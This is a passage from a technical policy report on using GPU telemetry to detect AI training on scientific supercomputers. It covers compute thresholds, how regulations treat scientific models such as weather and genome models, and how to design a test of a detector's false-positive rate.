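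On a broad reading, a developer who spent a million node-hours simulating molecules and then trained a general-purpose model on the results would have to add the simulation to the model's total compute. The simulation would add about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP if measured by the arithmetic performed, which is less than 0.2% of a 10^25 threshold. Measured by chip-hours, it would add about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 40% of the threshold. Under the Commission's exemption, the developer could leave the simulation out of the total by publishing its data.

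### One job or a year of jobs

Single jobs are much smaller than projects. An average 55-minute job on one Perlmutter node could do at most about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/2,400 of 10^22. A two-hour job would need about 1,100 nodes to reach 10^22, even if its compute were estimated from chip time. So a rule that ignored jobs below 10^22 FLOP would remove nearly all of the 298 false alarms per 10,000 jobs estimated for Perlmutter, without changing the detector.

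A developer could evade such a rule by splitting a training run into many short jobs, each continuing from a saved copy of the model. A monitor would therefore have to add up each customer's jobs, as Heim and colleagues do when they use total consumption as an upper limit. But a simulation project also consists of thousands of jobs under one account, so its total would again be large.

Adding up only the flagged jobs is a compromise. If a detector flagged 3.06% of the lattice project's work at random, the flagged jobs would total about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by chip time, which is below the 10^25 threshold but above 10^23. If the detector consistently misclassified the lattice code as training, it would flag all the work, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A size threshold can filter out scattered errors in a large project but not a systematic one, unless the monitor counts the arithmetic performed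 instead of estimating it from chip time.

### Rules that count chips

Some rules apply to a machine regardless of what it has run. Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster in one data centre with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP a second for AI training. That is about 100,000 H100s. Aurora's measured mixed-precision speed is about an eighth of this threshold, although its theoretical maximum is higher than its measured speed. *Keep the Future Human* uses the same figure to cap the speed at which anyone may run a finished model.

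The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower limit of 15,824 trillion FLOP a second in FP16 or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, each equivalent to 16 H100s. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links above 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Nine of Perlmutter's nodes with 40-gigabyte A100s exceed the memory limit, and the draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples.

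Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit formats and 50% utilisation. They add that very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Many university departments and hospitals own that many, so the rule would cover a lot of scientific computing that would fall below any FLOP threshold.

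Machines without GPUs are harder to classify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyses how well such agreements could be enforced and leaves ordinary processors and consumer GPUs out of scope. Its definition would exempt LineShine, the TOP500 leader. Scher and colleagues include any hardware that could be effectively repurposed for AI, which probably covers LineShine.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the size limit falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A low limit would therefore fall disproportionately on science, because research centres announce their machines, publish the number of chips and invite outside users. Inspectors could easily find a university's cluster of 100 chips even if they struggled to find secret ones of the same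 size.

Under the draft, the owner of a covered cluster would have to declare the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a light burden because cloud customers already work that way. The burden would be heavier for a laboratory that connects its GPUs directly to a microscope or a telescope.

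Simulations could continue in the monitored facilities, since the monitoring is meant to confirm that the chips do only non-AI work or permitted AI work. But if the technical body that runs the agreement decided that it could not verify this with sufficient confidence, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The decision would not depend on how many FLOP the simulations had used, so a small cluster running a program that looked like training could be shut down while a much larger one running an easily recognised program stayed on.

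## What happens when the scientists really are training a model?

When a detector flags a research group that is training a neural network, the alarm is correct, but the rule the detector is meant to enforce usually won't apply. Many scientific models are hundreds or thousands of times too small for the rules to cover, and several rules exclude large models that do only one kind of task. Models of genes and proteins are the main exception because some rules cover them specifically, but telemetry doesn't show which of these cases applies.

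### Networks that solve equations

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns to satisfy an equation, often without any data to imitate. Suppose a scientist wants the temperature u along a metal rod, which obeys ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x². The network takes a position x and a time t and returns a temperature. The residual, R = ∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x², is zero wherever the network's answer satisfies the equation. *Beyond Residuals* (2026) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces:

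L = (λ_r/N_r) Σ|R|² + (λ_b/N_b) Σ|B|² + (λ_d/N_d) Σ|u − u_measured|²

The first sum runs over N_r points inside the rod. The second runs over N_b points where the temperature is known in advance, such as the ends of the rod, and B is the error there. The third covers measurements, if there are any. The weights λ balance the three terms, and the result is sensitive to them.

Tahimi (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, works through the training cycle by hand for an equation with a single time derivative. Each step computes the network's output and its time derivative, evaluates the loss, sends gradients back through both, and updates the parameters. The trained network had a relative error of about 0.04%, although it had seen no data from the true solution. This is training in every technical sense, but a scientist could truthfully describe the job as solving an equation.

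The derivatives make each training step take a lot of computation for the size of the network. Training on the heat equation requires differentiating the network twice with respect to x, and then once more with respect to the parameters. *Tensor-Compressed and Fully-Quantized Training of Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) describes this as repeated backpropagation that uses a lot of memory and arithmetic. According to *Parameterized Representations via Implicit Stochastic Modulation* (2026), the computation becomes enormous when the order of the derivative or the number of dimensions is very large. Some solvers avoid part of this computation by estimating derivatives from the network's output at many randomly shifted points, which replaces backward passes with extra forward ones.

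Even so, typical PINNs are small. A network with five hidden layers of 100 units has about 41,000 parameters, so one forward pass takes about 82,000 FLOP per point. With 10,000 points, and a generous factor of 30 for the derivatives and the backward pass, a step takes 2.5 × 10^10 FLOP. A run of 100,000 steps takes 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP, or one forty-millionth of 10^23. At 2 trillion FLOP a second, about a tenth of an A100's FP32 peak, the run would finish in 21 minutes.

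The load should therefore not look much like language-model training. At that speed the chip takes 80 steps a second, so a once-a-second reading shows only their average. The matrices are small, the job uses little memory, and a single chip has no gradients to exchange. Many users choose FP32 or FP64 because rounding errors grow when the software differentiates repeatedly. These points are inferred from the arithmetic, not measured. A detector might well miss a PINN, but that would do no harm.

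### How large scientific models get

Developers often estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. *C3P* (2026), which applies the formula to genome models, calls it a common heuristic. The 6 comes from two FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four for the backward pass.

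In the table below, the figures for the two Evo models, which learn from DNA, come from the formula. The figure for AERIS, a weather model, is its measured speed times its projected duration. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) reports the figure for BrainLM, a model of brain scans, which comes from the developers' counter. The last column compares only the FLOP with each threshold and ignores what kind of model the rule covers.

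| Model | Parameters | Chips | Time | Training FLOP | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERIS, 2025 | 40 billion | 60,480 Intel GPUs | About 15 hours (projected) | 6 × 10^23 | 10^22, 10^23 |
| Evo 2, 2025 | 40 billion | 2,048 H100s | Several months | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 |
| Evo, 2024 | 7 billion | 64 GPUs, then 128 | Two weeks each | 1.3 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
| BrainLM, 2024 | 111 million | Not given | Not given | 2.1 × 10^20 | None |

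Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) built the model in *AERIS* at Argonne and ran it on nearly all of Aurora. They sustained 10.21 × 10^18 FLOP a second and processed 50 weather samples a second, and they project the 15 hours for 3 million samples from that speed. Their models range from 1.3 to 80 billion parameters. Each sample has about a million grid points, and the model treats every point as a token. If the smallest and largest models both read 3 million samples, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the smallest and 1.5 × 10^24 for the largest.

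Few groups can use a whole exascale machine. *Jigsaw* (2025) describes training weather models with several billion parameters on 256 GPUs, at a peak of 11 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run would take 105 days to reach 10^23 FLOP.

Evo 2 is the largest run in the table. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* gives a training time of several months on more than 2,000 H100s, and Nvidia gives the exact number of chips. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* gives 40 billion parameters and more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides (DNA letters, each one token). Here too, the count depends heavily on the method. If the run lasted 90 days, a monitor that credited every chip with its FP16 peak would count 1.6 × 10^25, seven times the formula's result.

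The first Evo model was far smaller. *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (2025) reports that training took two weeks on 64 GPUs and another two weeks on 128. Nvidia says the model was trained on 300 billion nucleotides.

Protein models cover a similar range. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale put the training compute of the largest version of its protein model, ESM3, at about 10^24 FLOP. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* estimates that Evo 2 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That would put AlphaFold at about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

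Interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms, are usually much smaller, and many have only a few million parameters. A simulation evaluates the potential at every time step, so a large network would be too slow.

National laboratories also train language models, some of them on genes. A team led from Argonne used two GPU supercomputers to train GenSLMs, a family of genome models. *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* (2024) describes how the team trained them first on 110 million microbial gene sequences and then on 1.5 million coronavirus genomes. A laboratory that trained an ordinary text model with 7 billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens. A well-funded project could realistically train on that scale, and most rules are written for text models.

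### What the rules cover

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which it defines partly by the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the combination of 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as only an indication of that. A narrow model can therefore meet both criteria and be out of scope, while a general one can be in scope without meeting them. The examples of out-of-scope models include one trained on weather patterns or physical systems with 10^24 FLOP, and a speech-transcription model of the same size, which generates text but can do little else. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a narrow weather model of any size. The guidelines are not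 binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

The Act has two exemptions for research. The definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(6) separately excludes models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Neither exemption covers a laboratory that publishes a general model for anyone to use.

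A laboratory can also come under the Act by modifying someone else's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a large public language model on physics papers would normally take far less.

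California's law covers "frontier" models, defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A weather model would fail both this definition and the compute test. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities when they do academic research.

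By contrast, the rescinded US order 14110 set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, whether or not they could do anything else. The table shows how three of the models above would fare.

| Rule | AERIS, 40 billion parameters | Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | BrainLM, 111 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Out: forecasts weather only | Probably out: generates DNA, not language | Out: too small and too narrow |
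| California | Out | Out | Out |
| US order 14110 (rescinded) | Out | In: biological data above 10^23 | Out |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, by FLOP alone | Approval and monitoring | Ban | Below all limits |

Evo 2's status under the EU rules is the least certain. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* calls it a general-purpose genomic model, and Nvidia lists DNA, RNA and protein among the kinds of data it handles. A regulator could argue that predicting the effects of mutations, designing genes and annotating genomes are distinct tasks. But the Commission justifies its modality test on the grounds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and a model that generates DNA does not do these things in the same way.

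### Why telemetry cannot decide

A developer could train a text model with AERIS's code, and the chips' power, memory and traffic would hardly differ. AERIS is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it borrows several components from Meta's Llama 3. Its matrix multiplications run in BF16, its optimiser is the widely used AdamW, and its chips sum gradients with an all-reduce. The optimiser update and gradient exchange account for most of the 9% gap between its peak and sustained speeds. If the million tokens in each sample were words instead of grid points, the run, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would pass the EU's indicative test.

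Detectors may still miss AERIS because its training step is very long. Each update uses 1,960 samples, which takes 39 seconds at 50 samples a second. Updates therefore repeat at a frequency far below those Kimpson and colleagues search at a building's meter, and a five-second recording would usually miss the update. The difficulty comes from the batch size and speed, so a language model that matched AERIS on both would be just as hard to catch.

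Network traffic can make a training run look partly like the climate simulation that the model is meant to replace. This happens with domain parallelism, in which software divides each weather map among chips and swaps the boundaries between them. *Jigsaw* uses a form of this method. Hatanpää and colleagues also describe it, but their own model, AERIS, avoids the exchanges by giving each chip separate windows of the map.

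Evo 2 might be easier to distinguish because it mixes attention, the central operation in transformers, with long convolutions, which software often computes using Fourier transforms. But detecting this mix would identify only the model's architecture. Someone could train the same architecture on English text, or use the same chips to run an ordinary transformer on DNA.

The legal tests also depend on events after training. A research exemption may end when the developer places the model on the market, and once a model counts as general-purpose, the EU's obligations extend back to the start of its pre-training. When the alarm goes off, the developer may not have decided whether to publish. Telemetry can show at most that training is under way and roughly how much computing it has used. The other facts needed for the legal tests have to come from the training data, the model's outputs and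 the developer's plans.

A public computing allocation can provide some of the information an inspector needs. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) acknowledges computing time on Perlmutter from an ALCC award, and its title states the subject and the method. An inspector who looked up that award would learn more about the run's legal status than from a year of power readings.

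### Should scientific models be exempt?

O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware monitoring should target frontier general-purpose systems, because watching the few developers who build them is easier and more worthwhile than watching the many start-ups and academic groups that use AI chips. By their account, each of these developers spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically uses over 100,000 H100s. Evo 2 used about a fiftieth as many chips. On this view, an alarm on a weather model wastes effort even when the detector correctly identifies training, because a better forecast does not help anyone launch a cyberattack.

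Monitoring can also harm the people being monitored. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that tools for observing advanced chips could be used to monitor legitimate users unreasonably. They also list workload classification as an open problem, so a broad rule would rely on a method that researchers are still developing.

The case for including biological models is that a model that writes working genes could help someone design a harmful one, even if it cannot hold a conversation. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers prompted the model Evo with a stretch of DNA and had it write new genes with related functions. The method works because genes with related functions often sit close together in microbes.

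Arc Institute tried to limit that risk by excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. ScienceBlog reports that the model then did no better than chance on some tasks with such viruses, and that attempts to elicit dangerous proteins produced effectively random sequences. But it says the exclusion is not a permanent guarantee, and anyone can download the model's weights and training code. Someone could continue training on the missing viruses with a small fraction of the original compute. Viral data also have legitimate uses. For example, the GenSLMs team trained on coronavirus genomes to identify dangerous variants.

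*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* objected that nobody had synthesised any of Evo 2's generated genomes and tested them in living cells. That objection weakened in September 2025, when researchers at Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The result shows that the models can write a working genome, but not that they can design a human pathogen.

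The argument for covering reusable models is more general. *AI for Biologists* (2026) uses the term "foundation model" for models that learn from broad data and can then serve many tasks, with or without further training, a definition close in wording to California's. If a rule is meant to catch powerful tools that many people can build on, excluding a model because it was trained on molecules rather than words looks arbitrary. But almost any large scientific model can be reused within its own field. AERIS, for example, can be fine-tuned for other forecasts but not to write malware.

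The answer should therefore depend on the rule's purpose. A rule about general capabilities has little reason to cover weather models of any size, but one about biological weapons has good reason to cover even small genome models. Compute is a poor way to identify those genome models. The first Evo model used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so Executive Order 14110's biological threshold would have missed it, even though its model family has designed functional genes. Detecting such models through telemetry would require a threshold low enough to cover a great deal of harmless research.

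### Simulations with a network inside

Many projects combine simulation with a trained network, and whether they count as training depends on whether the network's parameters are changing. In the simplest case the parameters are fixed, as when a molecular dynamics program uses a learned interatomic potential to compute the forces on atoms, or a climate model uses a small network to represent clouds. Both are inference inside a simulation, so an alarm on either would be a false positive.

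Interatomic potentials are an unusually hard case for a detector. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves, so the program must differentiate the predicted energy with respect to every atom's position. Most programs do this with a backward pass through the network. Each time step then contains a forward and a backward pass, as in training, but no optimiser update. The decision rules that Kimpson and colleagues tested at the level of a building's meter flagged nearly every simulated load of this kind. Judging by the published error rates, no one has tested a chip-level detector on a full molecular dynamics run with such a potential.

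Other projects retrain the network as they go. *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* describes a search for battery molecules in which the software computes the properties of some molecules, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to predict the properties of new ones. The chips alternate between non-training work, training and inference. Sometimes they do so within a single job, and then one label for the whole job would be wrong for most of its running time.

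Suppose such a search uses 10,000 GPU-hours on A100s and spends 5% of them on training. At the chips' peak FP16 rate, the whole project would count as 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring. The training alone would count as 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, far below that level.

In a third arrangement, the scientist trains the network inside the simulation. The software runs the simulation forward, compares the result with observations, and sends gradients back through both the equations and the network. The simulation steps are part of the forward and backward passes, so all the computation is training.

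| Project | Do the parameters change? | Label | Compute to count as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a fixed network | No | Not training | None |
| Simulation with periodic retraining | Only during retraining | Training for those periods | The retraining periods |
| Network trained through the simulation | At every step | Training | The whole run |
| PINN | At every step | Training | The whole run |

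The labels need start and end times for each training period. Workflow software already launches simulation and training as separate tasks, so it could record these times with little extra work, although an inspector would have to trust the log or check it. Without these times, a detector that correctly flagged ten minutes of retraining in a two-hour job could be scored as raising a false alarm, raising a correct alarm or missing most of a training run, depending on how someone labeled the job.

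## How would one build a test that measures the false-positive rate?

One would draw a random sample of jobs from a computing centre's log, remove those that train a model, run a finished detector over the rest, and count how many it flags. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 jobs with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The test needs little extra computing, because scientists would run most of the jobs anyway. Reliable labels and programs that are new to the detector are harder to get, and no public set of recordings has both.

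### The population and the unit

A false-positive rate holds only for a particular mix of programs, so the test needs a defined population, such as all jobs that ran on Perlmutter's GPU nodes in one month and did not train a model. The tester must also decide which jobs to exclude. Cankur dropped jobs from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs with an average GPU utilisation below 1%. Those filters make sense in a study of how scientists use GPUs, but in a detector test they would remove many jobs that crash early and much of the burn-in work.

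The test should count false positives per job rather than per 30-second window, because staff follow up on jobs. This requires a rule for how many flagged windows raise an alarm, and for whether one flagged chip is enough to flag a job that uses 512. Different rules can give different false-positive rates, so the testers should choose one before they see any results.

If a regulator adds up compute by project, the project is the right unit for the test, but there are far fewer projects than jobs. INCITE has 75 projects for 2026. If a detector flagged none of them, its false-positive rate for that year would be zero, but that result would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3.9% among similar projects in later years.

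### Labelling the jobs

Each job needs a label that does not depend on the telemetry. One workable rule is to label a job as training if it completes at least one optimiser update, the test that Kimpson applies to single windows. A training program that crashes while loading its data would then count as non-training. If a job mixes simulation with retraining, the start and end times recorded by the workflow software can separate the two, and an alarm outside the training periods counts as false.

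Launch commands are a poor source of labels. Cankur's keywords for AI jobs include "activation" and "detection", so a simulation of neutron activation (the process by which radiation makes a material radioactive) could count as machine learning. Training jobs that the labels miss distort the measured rate more. Suppose that 262 of 10,000 jobs train a model, which is Perlmutter's share if all its AI jobs are training, and that the labels miss a tenth of them. The test would count those 26 jobs as false positives when a detector correctly flagged them, so even a perfect detector would show a false-positive rate of 0.27% and could not get below 0.1%.

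Checking every alarm manually, by reading the source code and input files or asking the user, would remove most of these errors. The reviewers should also receive some unflagged jobs and should not know which jobs the detector flagged, because they might look harder for signs of training in those.

### Strata and their weights

Dividing the jobs into strata, or groups of similar work, shows which kinds of work the detector wrongly flags. If stratum h contains a share w_h of the centre's non-training jobs and the detector flags a share f_h of the jobs in that stratum, the overall false-positive rate is the sum of w_h × f_h over all strata. The weights w_h come from the scheduler's log. Allocation figures such as INCITE's are in node-hours, so they can serve as weights only for a rate per node-hour, not per job.

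The choice of weighting matters because a few long jobs can use most of a machine. On TX-Gaia, the MIT cluster behind the Supercloud recordings, jobs longer than a day used 70% of the GPU-hours, according to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026). A rate weighted by jobs would barely reflect those long runs, so the test should also report a rate weighted by GPU-hours.

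Existing benchmark suites and codes can fill most strata, although each leaves something out.

| Stratum | Ready-made programs | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and hardware tests | HPL, HPL-MxP, HPCG | Burn-in loops, days of short tuning runs |
| Climate and fluid codes | Small weather, fluid and heat codes in SPEChpc | Radiation calculations, regular output |
| Lattice field theory | Solver tests from lattice libraries | The other calculations between solves |
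| Molecular dynamics | Standard inputs for GROMACS and LAMMPS | Learned potentials, frequent saving of positions |
| Electronic structure | Standard inputs for VASP or Quantum ESPRESSO | FP16 codes, jobs that leave GPUs idle |
| AI inference | Public language and image models | Irregular requests from real users |
| Everything else | None | Nearly all of it |

HPCG, a companion to Linpack (HPL), solves a sparse system of equations and spends most of its time waiting for memory. It should be easy to distinguish from training, so a stratum with equal parts HPL and HPCG would have an average false-positive rate that describes neither. Inference also needs its own stratum, which would show whether it causes most of the false positives that Rahman and Tajdari report.

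Computing centres also publish suites of programs they use to compare vendors' offers for a new machine. These suites are useful because each centre chose its programs to represent its own users, but any AI training tasks need to be separated out first. The suite for JUPITER, a German supercomputer, includes GROMACS and a climate model, but also a program that trains language models. MLPerf HPC, a benchmark suite for scientific machine learning, consists of training tasks, such as teaching a network to find extreme weather in climate data. An alarm on a training task is correct, so these tasks should count towards the detection rate, with a note of how many fall below the rule's threshold.

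Sampling each stratum equally is tempting but weakens the overall result. If the detector makes no errors and n_h is the number of jobs tested in stratum h, the 95% upper limit on the overall rate is approximately

3 × the largest value of w_h / n_h.

With 50 jobs in each of six strata, one of which makes up half of the centre's work, the upper limit on the overall false-positive rate is 3 × 0.5/50 = 3%. Drawing the 300 jobs in proportion to each stratum's share of the work instead lowers the limit to 1%. Testers who worry about a small stratum, such as lattice codes, can then add jobs to it, which lowers that stratum's own limit but not the overall one.

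### Real jobs and failed jobs

Benchmark runs are shorter and more uniform than real jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs took about 65 hours, or just under three minutes each on average, whereas a single-node job on Perlmutter lasts about 55 minutes. Longer jobs give a detector more chances to make a mistake, and they change as they run. On TX-Gaia, jobs starting and stopping explained only 31% of the variance in the cluster's power from one five-minute interval to the next. The rest came from changes within running jobs, which a looped kernel would not reproduce.

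The test should also include jobs that fail. A simulation may hang while its chips wait for a message that never arrives, or it may run out of memory, restart automatically and crash again at the same point. A restart loop has a regular rhythm and fills the memory each time, so a detector could plausibly mistake it for training. A random sample from the log includes such jobs about as often as they occur, while a test built from benchmarks would have to cause the failures deliberately.

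### Keeping the test separate from the fitting

Leakage occurs when information about the test jobs reaches the detector during fitting, so that the test partly measures memorization. The plainest case is splitting one run's windows between the fitting data and the test. Neighbouring windows in Rahman and Tajdari's data share half of their readings, so such a split would be close to testing on the fitting data. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this by keeping each run's windows together. But their 26,496 windows came from 1,396 runs, about 19 windows each. If all the windows of a run succeed or fail together, a confidence interval that treats the windows as independent is about four times too narrow.

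Chips in the same job cause a similar problem. The labelled Supercloud data that Tang and colleagues released contain more than 17,000 GPU recordings from 3,430 jobs, about five per job, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. If someone split such data at random by recording, a test recording from a five-GPU job would have a 99.8% chance of having at least one other recording from the same job in the fitting data.

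A program's readings also vary from day to day, even on one chip. In an exploratory check, Kimpson used about four minutes of recordings of a language model generating text as a reference for that work. Of the rest of the same run, 11% failed to match the reference, as did 29% of the same work on other days. Recordings from one afternoon therefore understate the variation.

The false-positive rate differs most between programs the detector was trained on and programs new to it. All versions of a program should therefore go on the same side of the split between training and test data, and so should codes that share their main solver, since two lattice codes built on one library may run nearly the same loop. The test should then report separate rates for known and new programs. A few dozen applications account for most of the computing at many centres, so the training data might cover the programs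 behind 70% of the jobs. If the detector flagged 0.1% of those jobs and 2% of the others, the centre's rate would be 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%, and about 90% of the false alarms would come from users with unusual codes.

The testers should also hold out whole sites and chip makers. A new site has different cooling, power limits and software. The programs run there should also be new to the detector, whereas many of the programs in Rahman and Tajdari's tests on unfamiliar GPU models were not. Holding out a chip maker is harder because NVML exists only on Nvidia chips, while Frontier uses AMD's and Aurora uses Intel's. The testers would have to match each counter to its nearest equivalent, and utilisation may not mean the same thing on different makers' chips. A current probe avoids this problem, but nobody has yet tested one of these detectors on another maker's chip.

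Choosing the threshold is also a form of fitting. Kimpson set his threshold on one day's recordings and counted false alarms on another's. In a formal test, the developers would hand over the finished detector, including its threshold, before anyone opened the test data. If they could revise the detector after seeing the results, they would gradually fit it to the test set.

### How many jobs, and at what cost

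The rule of three gives the smallest useful test, but a good detector could easily fail it. The next table shows how many jobs are needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below the limit when the test allows a few errors. The last column assumes that the detector's true rate is a quarter of the limit.

| Errors allowed | Jobs for a limit of 1% | Jobs for a limit of 0.1% | Chance that the detector passes |
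|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | About 7,800 | 87% |

A detector with a quarter of the maximum allowed false-positive rate would fail a 299-job test more often than it passed. The testers must fix the number of jobs and the number of errors allowed in advance. If they kept adding jobs after each error until the detector passed, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

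These figures assume independent jobs, and random sampling from a log provides them. If a fifth of the sampled jobs run VASP, that is because a fifth of the centre's jobs do. The result then describes that centre in that month, and it may not hold for other programs or another centre. A test that starts from a list of 30 programs and runs each ten times is weaker. With m jobs per program and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on the same program, N jobs are worth about

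N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 jobs are worth about 55, and a perfect score gives an upper limit of about 5%. Adding programs helps much more than repeating them.

Jobs that Cankur did not count as machine learning averaged about 20 GPU-hours on Perlmutter in 2023, or five hours on a four-GPU node. A test of 300 such jobs would cover about 1,500 node-hours, and one of 3,000 would cover 15,000, about 1.5% of the average allocation for the ten INCITE projects that OLCF highlighted for 2026. Reading NVML does not slow a job, so the centre could record jobs its users were running anyway. Only stress tests, staged failures and programs missing from the log would need extra computing time. Staff time for labelling is probably the larger expense.

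Testing with an external probe would take more time and storage. One instrumented chip would take 115 days to run 3,000 55-minute jobs back to back, and it could not run jobs that need several servers. At Gargiulo and Kulp's full sampling rate, with two bytes per sample, the recordings would fill about 190 terabytes. They found that keeping one sample in 256 lowered accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%, and doing so would cut the storage to less than one terabyte.

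### Recordings that already exist

Several computing centres and research groups have published recordings that a tester could reuse. Samsi, Weiss, Bestor and colleagues (2021) released *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, from which Tang and colleagues took their labelled jobs. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies, Incentive Structures and their Impact* (2025) compares data released from several supercomputers, including Fugaku in Japan and Adastra in France. NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, publishes power readings from its machine Eagle, and its *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* covers Eagle's successor, Kestrel. Phillips's *Peregrine HPC Energy Research* provides job records from an older NLR machine. *Characterization of high-resolution AI data center training workloads* describes recordings of training on eight-GPU servers.

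| Recordings | Contents | Main gap for this test |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud, all jobs | GPU power ten times a second, scheduler log | Program labels for most jobs |
| MIT Supercloud, labelled jobs | 3,430 deep-learning jobs on V100 GPUs | No simulations |
| Marconi100 | CPU, memory and node power every 20 seconds | No separate GPU readings |
| Fugaku | Job summaries and node power | No GPUs |
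| Adastra | Average power per job for 30,570 jobs | No changes during a job |
| Eagle | Power of every node once a minute, 2019–2024 | Too slow to show a training step |
| Peregrine | Power over time, with application categories | A classifier guessed some of the categories |
| Kestrel | AI training and inference | No simulations |
| H100 and B200 servers | 32 training sessions, plus 40 on consumer GPUs | No non-training work |
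| Gargiulo and Kulp | 250 five-second non-AI recordings | One chip, looped kernels |
| Kimpson | Ten non-AI runs, 2.4 hours in all | One chip, synthetic programs |

The full Supercloud data may be the most useful of these, since they cover whatever people ran on the cluster. They would be difficult to label because the publishers removed or anonymised identifying details. The licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* found that the GPU timestamps were five hours out of step with the job records for part of the period, so a tester who didn't correct for this could attach readings to the wrong jobs.

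Combining the two H200 collections would not fill the gap either. Kimpson sampled the current about 50 times more slowly than Gargiulo and Kulp did, and did not filter out faster signals, which can distort the recordings of an idle chip. If a detector were fitted to one collection and tested on the other, its results would partly reflect differences in the recording equipment.

Perlmutter's telemetry comes closest to what the test needs because it has GPU counters and scheduler records from real jobs, but Cankur and colleagues explain that only authorised users can obtain it. NERSC's staff could run a detector on it and publish only the counts. However, the centre records one reading every ten seconds, which gives three readings in a 30-second window, while Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses thirty. The staff would have to record the sampled jobs more often, or the developers would have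 to refit the classifier to less frequent readings.

### What to report

A single overall false-positive rate doesn't show which programs cause the alarms or how much training the detector still catches, the two things a scientist and a regulator most need to know. The table below is a template with invented numbers for a test of 1,000 non-training jobs, sampled in proportion to a centre's workload. The upper limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

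| Stratum | Jobs | False alarms | Rate | Upper limit | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic structure | 350 | 0 | 0% | 0.9% | None |
| Molecular dynamics | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | Code with a learned potential, 4 of 5 jobs |
| Climate and fluid codes | 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% | None |
| AI inference | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% | Prompt processing, 2 of 12 |
| Lattice field theory | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% | None |
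| Benchmarks and hardware tests | 50 | 3 | 6.0% | 14.8% | HPL-MxP, 3 of 4 |
| Everything else | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% | Image processing, 1 of 9 |
| All non-training jobs | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | Code with a learned potential |

In this example, the overall rate looks good, but a chemist who uses the learned potential would trigger a false alarm on four out of five jobs. The lattice codes triggered no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because with only 50 jobs, the true rate could still be 5.8%. A fuller version would add the number of distinct programs in each stratum and separate the programs the detector learned from.

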